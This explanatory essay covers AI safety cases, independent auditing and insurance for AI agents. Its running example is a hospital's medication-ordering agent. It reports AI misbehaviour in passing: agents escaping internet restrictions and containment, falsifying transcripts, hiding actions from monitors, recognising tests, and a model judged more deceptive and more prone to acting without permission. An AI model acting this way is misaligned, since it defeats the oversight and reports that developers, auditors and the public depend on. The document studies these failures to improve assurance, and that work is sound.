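The proof supports claim 2 however the language model behaves, but claims 3 and 4 depend heavily on its behavior. Long points out that safety engineers usually argue about harm from intended use and leave out deliberate misuse. The hospital has to address misuse too, because outsiders can send letters that the agent will read.

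The top claim depends on all five smaller claims, so it can be quite doubtful even when each of them looks strong. Suppose the hospital puts the chance that each is false at 5%, 1%, 6%, 5% and 3%. If the claims fail independently, there is about an 18.5% chance that at least one is false. However the claims are related, that chance can't exceed 20%, the sum of the five.

### Why more evidence may add little confidence

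The hospital could try to reduce its doubt about claim 3 by adding a second line of evidence to the simulation, such as a review in which outside pharmacists check orders that the agent proposed in shadow mode. Suppose each has a 10% chance of misleading, meaning that it gives a good result that doesn't justify the claim. If the two are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

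But both use the hospital's definition of a serious error, a dose more than double or less than half of the right one. For a drug such as lithium, a dose 50% too high can be dangerous. The simulation's grader and the outside pharmacists would both pass it, because both follow the definition. Let *s* be the chance that the shared specification is wrong, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that each line misleads when the specification is right. The chance that both mislead is

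*s* + (1 − *s*)*ab*

With *s* at 5% and *a* and *b* each at 10%, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. The shared specification makes the joint doubt about six times as large as the 1% it would otherwise be.

A third line of evidence, as good as the others and using the same specification, would lower the doubt only from 5.95% to about 5.1%. Further tests could never bring it below 5%. If the hospital instead spent the money on checking its definition with specialists and halved *s*, the doubt would fall to about 3.5%.

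The formula assumes that a wrong specification always makes both lines of evidence misleading, that nothing else connects them, and that either line, if sound, would be enough to support the claim. The second assumption is often false. The two lines might use the same patient records, or the agent might recognise both as tests. If the second line has a 40% chance of misleading whenever the first does, instead of 10%, the joint doubt rises to 8.8%. The result is different from the chance that the agent is unsafe, because an agent can be safe even when the evidence for its safety is poor.

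The hardest number to estimate is *s*. The hospital could count how many of the 40 requirements it wrote for its previous ordering software later had to be corrected. If it corrected two, the estimate is 5%, but with so few requirements the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to check next than for giving an exact figure in a safety case.

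### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so. The argument doesn't extend to companies that build products on these models, such as the hospital's supplier, so the hospital would need a case about the product even if the underlying model had one.

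*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names three usual arguments that a model is safe: it lacks dangerous abilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or it is unlikely to attempt harm.

The UK AI Security Institute has worked on templates for safety cases. One from 2024 shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm by hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the main claim. The template makes weak steps in the argument easier to find. For example, a reviewer can ask whether the testers gave the model enough computing time to show what it can do.

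That template can't help a developer whose model passes the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the institute's simulated company network in every completed run, so a model like that would need a different argument. The institute has no plan to impose a format. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help industry develop good practice but says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

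Developers have published a few documents of this kind. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic committed to developing an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and judged that risk very low but not completely negligible. Customers had been using the model since May, so the report came too late to inform the original release, though it could inform later decisions.

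Many of these documents define "acceptable" risk poorly. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The hospital's case can fail because it contains a number that the evidence might not support, but a case for "acceptable" risk can hardly fail if the developer decides afterwards what the word means.

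#### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

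Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documentation should cover:

- **Alignment training.** The developer reviews training data and scoring, repairs tasks that reward cheating, and tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security isolate the model. Red teams attack them continuously, and the developer keeps records that nobody can alter.
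- **Monitoring.** Monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. A run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

Another member of the team then looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice president review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

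The events before the Hugging Face break-in show that, of these rules, the one about new findings would matter most. The automatic stop would probably not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond to that alert. But the discovery on 5 July that agents controlled the package service would have triggered the plan to pause, because it contradicted any claim that they were contained.

OpenAI resumed the paused training on 1 October, three days after publishing the proposal. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of agents had tried to break out of the strengthened environment, and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. The article doesn't mention a safety case. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving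 to the next stage.

#### One claim divided into four

OpenAI also agreed in November to let four outside organisations carry out assessments that complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess. In plainer words, they are:

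1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims 2 and 3 both depend partly on claim 4, so they are not fully independent evidence. Testers and monitors often recognise subversion by reading a model's written reasoning. If a model can plan subversion without writing anything revealing, the tests and the usage records could both fail to show it for the same reason. A failure of claim 4 would then correspond to *s* in the formula, and further tests that rely on written reasoning would add little.

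The same applies to layers of protection. OpenAI says that if one of its layers fails, others can help prevent harm. This works best when the layers have different weaknesses, unlike the supposedly separate test environments in the Hugging Face incident, which all shared one package service.

### Paperwork written to confirm a decision

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case. The 2009 Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case had missed the danger that leaking or overflowing fuel could reach a very hot pipe. Those responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise that documented this belief. But the RAF had modified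 the aircraft during those years, and some of the changes, including the equipment for refuelling in the air, had added to the danger.

Leveson, who developed CAST, has given a psychological explanation for such failures. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. The hospital's supplier could write its whole case in good faith and still never ask what happens when a laboratory renames a test.

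Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar in AI. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve. He thinks the companies would probably continue dangerously with the reviewers' approval.

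Westover also argues that a check before deployment may come too late, like braking only once a car is near a cliff. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this because it applies during training, but it doesn't address his point that thieves could steal a company's research and use it to build dangerous models elsewhere.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's list but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one. A developer can deal with every risk on a list and still miss the one that matters because the list omits it.

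### Reviewers who look for defeaters

The best answer to the Nimrod criticism is to have reviewers try to refute the safety case and record every defeater they find. They shouldn't judge the case by whether it is convincing, since a well-written one usually is.

A reviewer could challenge claim 3 by searching the incident records for serious errors that contradict it. They could also challenge the evidence, for instance by checking whether the grader catches planted mistakes. Even if the evidence is sound, the claim may not follow from it. The agent may have handled 300,000 simulated cases without a serious error only because it recognised them as tests.

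The writers then have to answer each defeater by collecting new evidence, openly accepting the remaining doubt, or narrowing the claim. For example, if the simulation includes no dialysis patients, the hospital can exclude those patients from the safety case and have pharmacists place their orders.

The hospital can also test its reviewers by planting ten known flaws in a copy of the case, such as a wrong version number or an assumption that contradicts the ward's rules. Suppose the reviewers find six of the ten, along with 12 genuine flaws. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the case had about 20, and eight remain. Genuine flaws are probably harder to find, so eight is a low estimate. This test would have exposed a review like the Nimrod's, in which an independent adviser supported the safety case without checking it properly.

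METR and Redwood Research provided a real example of a defeater in October 2026. According to The Straits Times, they had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Any argument that relied on that monitoring was unsound while the weakness existed. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Until someone verifies them, a reviewer should treat the defeater as unresolved. How many defeaters a reviewer finds depends partly on who they are and what they can see.

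### When the case should lapse

A safety case becomes a formality if nobody revisits it, even if its first reviewers were thorough. The hospital's safety case should therefore list the changes that invalidate it, as its test report does, and also say which claims each change affects. A new language model invalidates claims 3 and 4 but not claim 2. A change to the laboratory's software means that claims 2 and 3 need to be reviewed again.

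Chen builds such limits into a safety-case procedure for systems with several agents. The procedure approves rules provisionally, for one context and one set of models, and lists the remaining risks and what the operator must monitor. In Chen's experiments, a rule that eliminated the richest agent after a failure was the safest of five for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents eliminated on average. The same rule was the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% eliminated. A safety case based on the Gemini results would therefore mislead an operator who switched to Claude.

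A safety claim that rests on tests should also lapse when the system fails in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Developers should handle a lapsed safety case in roughly this way, although OpenAI decided for itself when the new evidence was good enough.

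A hospital can realistically let a safety case lapse only if its staff can manage without the system. If a pharmacist or doctor needs five minutes for each of the hospital's 1,370 daily orders, taking over from the agent requires about 114 hours of work a day. A hospital that has cut those staff will be under pressure to find the case still valid, whatever the reviewers report. The hospital should therefore include backup staff in the case and practise the changeover.

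Searching for defeaters works better for the hospital than for a frontier developer. The hospital's claims are narrow and have a numerical limit, so its reviewers know what would count against them. For a very capable general-purpose model, the search can expose a bad safety case but can't produce a good one. If Westover is right that nobody can yet write a good one, honest reviewers would have to keep rejecting the cases they receive.

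Companies sometimes accept that answer. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and hoped to train later models from the same base. A company would lose far more by stopping frontier training altogether.

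## Independent auditors: who checks, and with what access

The hospital's supplier reports that outside experts tested the agent and found no serious flaw. How much this should reassure the hospital depends on what the experts could see, whether they had a reason to be lenient, and whether the supplier could have withheld a worse report.

As a hypothetical example of how much access matters, suppose the hospital thinks before the test that there is a 20% chance the agent has a serious flaw. Experts who can read the agent's instructions, logs and earlier test results would find such a flaw 80% of the time, while those who can only use the finished product would find it 30% of the time. Assume that neither group reports a flaw that doesn't exist.

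| How the experts worked | Chance of a clean report if the agent is flawed | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, one test, published whatever it finds | 20% | 4.8% |
| Full access, but they play down one in four of the flaws they find | 40% | 9.1% |
| Full access, but the supplier can commission five tests and publish only a clean one | 67% | 14.4% |
| Finished product only, one test, published whatever it finds | 70% | 14.9% |
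| All three weaknesses together | over 99.9% | 20% |

In the last row the hospital has learned nothing, even though competent experts ran all the tests. The figures for five tests assume that each test has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If the supplier could commission only one test, its right to withhold the report would not weaken a clean result that it did publish. The hospital would only have to remember that a supplier that publishes no report may be withholding a bad result.

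### How outsiders have tested frontier models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When developers do give outsiders more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing.

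Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access is too late or too limited. A model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to work inside AI companies. However, the Hugging Face incident supports the argument, since no test before a public release would have included the research model behind most of that attack.

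Governments also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The center's findings might help the hospital judge whether the underlying model is easy to misuse, but they would not cover dosing.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

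Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as its models. They warn against judging a whole organisation by a test of one part, since harm can also come from weak security, poor decisions or models the company uses only internally. An auditor would check the company's claims and compare what it does with its policies, the law and good industry practice.

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

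- **AAL-1** was the best that existing practice offered in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors assess risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's assurances for granted.
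- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and call for research and early trials. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the top of the scale as verification good enough for a treaty, which rival governments would have to trust. They also discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected an official test.

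The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack illustrate how the levels differ. An AAL-1 audit of a released model would probably not have found them, because they concerned an unreleased model and how staff responded to alerts. An AAL-2 auditor who read the incident records and interviewed the staff on call could have found them. But that auditor might notice nothing if a company deleted the records first, and only the highest level is meant to rule out undetected deletion.

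An auditor has to consider deception by AI agents as well as by the company. Agents can falsify their own transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, so an honest company could unknowingly give an auditor false records.

Deep access may require a company to reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, a method familiar from other industries. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for them. This needs more caution, given the errors that METR's AI assistants made in the Hugging Face investigation.

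Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit if companies commissioned more of them. This is a reason to read its case for audits critically, but it hardly affects the description of what each level can detect.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies later signed the voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

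In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement and said the team would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to read the material and report their conclusions. It also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

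Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | What evaluators see | Who decides whether to publish |
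|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic has to give permission |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator |
| Highest, METR | Nearly what an employee sees | The evaluator, though Anthropic can ask for certain details to be removed |

In the highest tier, Anthropic can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, so readers can tell roughly what is missing from its report. In the lowest tier, readers of a review can't tell whether Anthropic refused permission to publish other reviews.

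Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He says banks get whole teams of inspectors, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. Six researchers could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

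Whether six people are enough depends on what they are looking for. Suppose they can read one in 20 of the company's safety documents, chosen at random. If a bad practice is visible in 20 documents, they have a 64% chance of reading at least one of them. The chance falls to 5% for a reckless decision that appears in only one document. Staff who feel free to talk could improve these odds considerably by telling them where to look.

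In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

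On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz considers them good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord and calls them a first phase. Assessors with a fixed question, such as whether training rewarded subversion, may answer it well, but they are less likely than people with an employee's access to come across a problem that nobody had asked about.

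METR's position at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, nine months after Brundage and colleagues set that level as a near-term goal. It doesn't seem to go much further, because METR still depends on records and tools that Anthropic runs and would find it hard to prove that nothing was missing. OpenAI's agreements are a smaller step beyond practice in January.

### What California requires of auditors

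Companies arranged all of this voluntarily. California has begun to regulate the auditors, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but neither law requires developers to be audited.

#### Registration under AB 1405

California's AB 1405 regulates anyone who performs a "covered" audit, which assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in the state without registering with its Government Operations Agency, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq. Applicants must list their qualifications, the laws they audit against and the standards their procedures follow. The agency has until 1 December 2027 to open the register.

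The law has three main rules on independence:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.

The audit report must give the scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, and the corrections needed for any deficiencies. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety standards and the audit's limitations, and include a signed and dated statement of compliance. Auditors must keep reports for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

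The description of limitations may be the most useful part for the hospital, since an auditor would naturally list there the records it never saw. But a test of dosing accuracy might not be a covered audit unless a state law requires controls on dosing. The hospital would then have to write similar rules into its own contract. It would also need to secure the right to see the report, because a duty to keep a report doesn't include showing it to customers.

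The 12-month rule applies to people who move from the company to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason to please it. Such moves are common in a small field. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which helps the state prepare its AI safety rules. A strict waiting period would make auditors more independent, but it could also drive away experts by keeping them out of their field for a year.

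#### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier. The Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable measures and methods. Each IVO must report annually on its methods, any changes in its governance, and the funding that bears on its independence. To reduce duplicate work, the agency must allow companies to reuse earlier audits done against similar requirements, though someone still has to check what those audits left out.

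A company might ask for an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the bill's history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, an earlier draft would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have made certificates far more valuable to developers, who would have been more tempted to look for a lenient auditor. The weaker wording reduces that temptation, but it also gives companies less reason to be audited.

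### The executive order and the expert group

On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the deadlines. The order requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, whereas SB 813 had given it until the start of 2028. The order also convened experts to consider stronger laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), they were to examine whether frontier developers should have to host an IVO on their premises, and whether an IVO should have to verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file with the state. They were also to consider an emergency shutdown mechanism that an IVO would test regularly, and wider incident reporting.

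Newsom published the group's recommendations in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The group calls for the state to set minimum standards, which companies now largely set for themselves, and for independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continuously with sufficient access, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could withdraw the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise.

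An audit would therefore be adequate if it met standards that the state has not yet written. The recommendations specify who should write those standards and who should see the audit results, but "sufficient access" could mean anything from access to a special version of the model to working on site at the laboratory. The recommendations would not be binding without new legislation.

One of the four experts was Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of private regulators that governments license and developers pay. The group also recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would stop developers from choosing their own, the part of that arrangement critics attack most.

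### When the audited company chooses and pays

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from the hospital's supplier and believes that a damaging report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. The report would cost it $400,000 in expected income over the following year. That could lead even an honest auditor to call a flaw moderate instead of serious, or to decide not to spend another week investigating a suspicion.

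Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

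METR wasn't paid for its Hugging Face report, but concern about future invitations still affected the drafting. An auditor that doesn't need a company's money may still need its permission for access, so any alternative to the present arrangement has to address access as well as money.

If the state chose a frontier developer's auditor, perhaps at random from a list, the auditor would no longer risk losing its next contract by writing a harsh report. But few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so a random choice might produce one that knows biological risks well and has never examined a training system. A new auditor would also spend its first weeks learning what the last one knew. State assignment would also achieve little if the company could delay or limit access, so the state would need the power to require cooperation.

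**Pooled or public funding.** Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. No single company could then punish an auditor by cancelling its fee. But large contributors could threaten to leave a voluntary fund, and a government could cut public money after an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. Under pooled funding, companies would also still control auditors' access to their systems. More than 200 researchers and evaluators addressed this in an open letter urging developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and full control over the groups' reports. If a company disliked one group's report, the other groups would still be evaluating it.

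California's expert group also recommends a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service intended to widen access to AI. This could help outsiders gain the skills to audit, since Hatheway reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry. While audits remain voluntary, though, a surcharge would make them more expensive for the companies that agree to them.

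**Payment by insurers.** AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if they get it wrong. But an insurer has reason to care only about the losses it would have to pay, up to the policy limit.

**An overseer of auditors.** Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies could still pay their auditors, but a lenient auditor would risk losing its accreditation. The body would need some of the same scarce experts, and if it checked only paperwork, it would reward auditors for thorough documentation even when they had not searched thoroughly for flaws. To address this,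 it could give several auditors a system with known flaws and compare what they find, much as the hospital tested the reviewers of its safety case.

These changes all aim to make auditors more willing to report problems. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology raises a problem that would remain even with perfectly independent auditors. Organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies without strong legal duties will stage tests to reassure the public. Both could be right, since a law can force a company to open its files but can't make its engineers volunteer what is missing from them. Siegel-Singh's suggestion that evaluators share their work would help in either case, because other evaluators could then see how thorough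 the first ones had been.

The hospital can change who chooses the auditor without waiting for legislation. Suppose ten hospitals use the same agent and an audit costs $300,000. If each pays $30,000, they can hire the auditor themselves, receive the report directly and decide whether to hire the same auditor again. The supplier would still control access to the agent's logs and instructions, so the hospitals should negotiate that access before they sign the purchase contract, when the supplier has the most to lose by refusing.

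## What insurers require

An audit may find some of the agent's faults before they hurt anyone, but someone still has to pay for the harm the others cause. The hospital can pay for it itself or buy insurance. If it buys insurance, an underwriter, who decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, has to estimate how often the agent will cause losses, how much each will cost, and whether many customers could have losses at once. The underwriter also has to judge whether the hospital knows of dangers it hasn't disclosed.

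### From error rates to money

Suppose a serious dosing error costs $400,000 on average in compensation, legal fees and further treatment, and the system handles 500,000 orders a year. After 300,000 simulated orders without a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one error per 100,000 orders, or five a year, which would cost $2 million. With only 30,000 failure-free tests, the bound would be 50 errors a year, or $20 million.

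Both figures are pessimistic bounds on the hospital's average losses, because they assume the agent has the highest error rate that the tests can't rule out. The true rate is probably lower. The hospital knows of one serious error in its first year, and if staff notice only half of such errors, a reasonable estimate is two a year, costing $800,000. To set a premium, an insurer would start from an estimate like this and add its expenses, a profit and a charge for uncertainty. More tests mainly reduce that charge.

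An average cost calculated from a few years of claims can also be too low. Suppose nine serious errors in ten cost $100,000 each and the tenth costs $3.1 million, so the average is still $400,000. If the hospital has about one serious error a year, there is a 74% chance that it will have no large claim in three years. An insurer relying on those three years would estimate the average at $100,000, a quarter of the true average.

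AI losses in general vary far more than this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, lists a loss of 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. The settlement was about copied books, although CSIS attributes both losses to systems that confidently generate false content. Averaging the two would not help an underwriter price either risk. The hospital's risk is easier to price because malpractice insurers already know roughly what an overdose costs, whoever ordered it.

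Insurers usually use past claims to estimate how often losses will occur. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this won't work well for AI agents because the technology changes faster than claims accumulate. The paper recommends using test scores in place of the missing claims data and charging customers by how much they use their agents. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, so the company would benefit if insurers took this advice. The advice is still sound for the hospital, since 500,000 orders a year carry more risk than 50,000.

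Underwriters would have to choose the right test scores for each purpose. An insurer can use a red team's success rate to help compare two agents, but to estimate how many claims to expect, it needs results from simulated or real orders that resemble the hospital's own.

The company also compared public data on AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. Each year, its index of incidents roughly doubled and its index of use grew about four and a half times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the largest losses are growing, as lawsuits shift from invented refunds to deaths. If both trends are real, an insurer could have several good years and then one claim that costs more than all the premiums it has collected.

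### Customers who know more than the insurer

Suppose half the hospitals that use the agent each expect $400,000 of losses a year, and the other half, which check its orders less carefully, each expect $2 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge every hospital at least $1.2 million a year. That is three times the careful hospitals' expected losses, so many of them would decline. If they all did, the insurer's remaining customers would each cost it an average of $2 million a year.

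Insurers face adverse selection when the firms most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy cover. An October 2025 report from the Geneva Association, an international insurance think tank, found signs of this in a survey of 600 people who make or influence business insurance decisions in six countries. Over 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and demand was higher among firms with greater exposure or severe past failures.

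A customer may also become less careful once it is insured, a problem known as moral hazard. The hospital might cut its pharmacists' rechecks because the insurer will pay for errors the rechecks would have caught. Insurers often respond by making the customer pay the first part of every loss. The Geneva Association suggests that they also write audits, outside certification, reporting duties and limits on use into the policy.

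Such terms only help if the insurer checks that the customer keeps to them. According to CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, Trout and colleagues report, while only one business in five told the consulting firm Deloitte that it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These surveys give little reason to trust the underwriters' confidence, though they don't prove the underwriters wrong, because they asked different people different questions.

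### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works because losses usually happen to different customers at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. It expects ten losses, or $100 million in claims. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%, so $200 million would almost always cover the claims.

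Now suppose all the hospitals use the same language model and every loss comes from a defect in it. Each hospital still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the insurer still expects to pay an average of $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the other it owes $10 billion, of which its $200 million would cover 2%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If σ is the standard deviation of one customer's yearly loss, ρ the correlation between any two customers' losses, and *N* the number of customers, then the standard deviation of the average loss per customer is

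σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

Here σ is about $1 million. With no correlation, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer is about $31,000 for 1,000 customers and $1,000 for a million. With a correlation of only 0.05, it is about $225,000 for 1,000 customers and $222,000 for a million. Selling more policies then barely reduces the uncertainty, which stays at more than twice the expected loss of $100,000.

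Insurers could limit how many of their customers depend on one model, but Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Even if the 1,000 hospitals were spread evenly across three models, a defect in one could cost $3.3 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, as quoted by CSIS, that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

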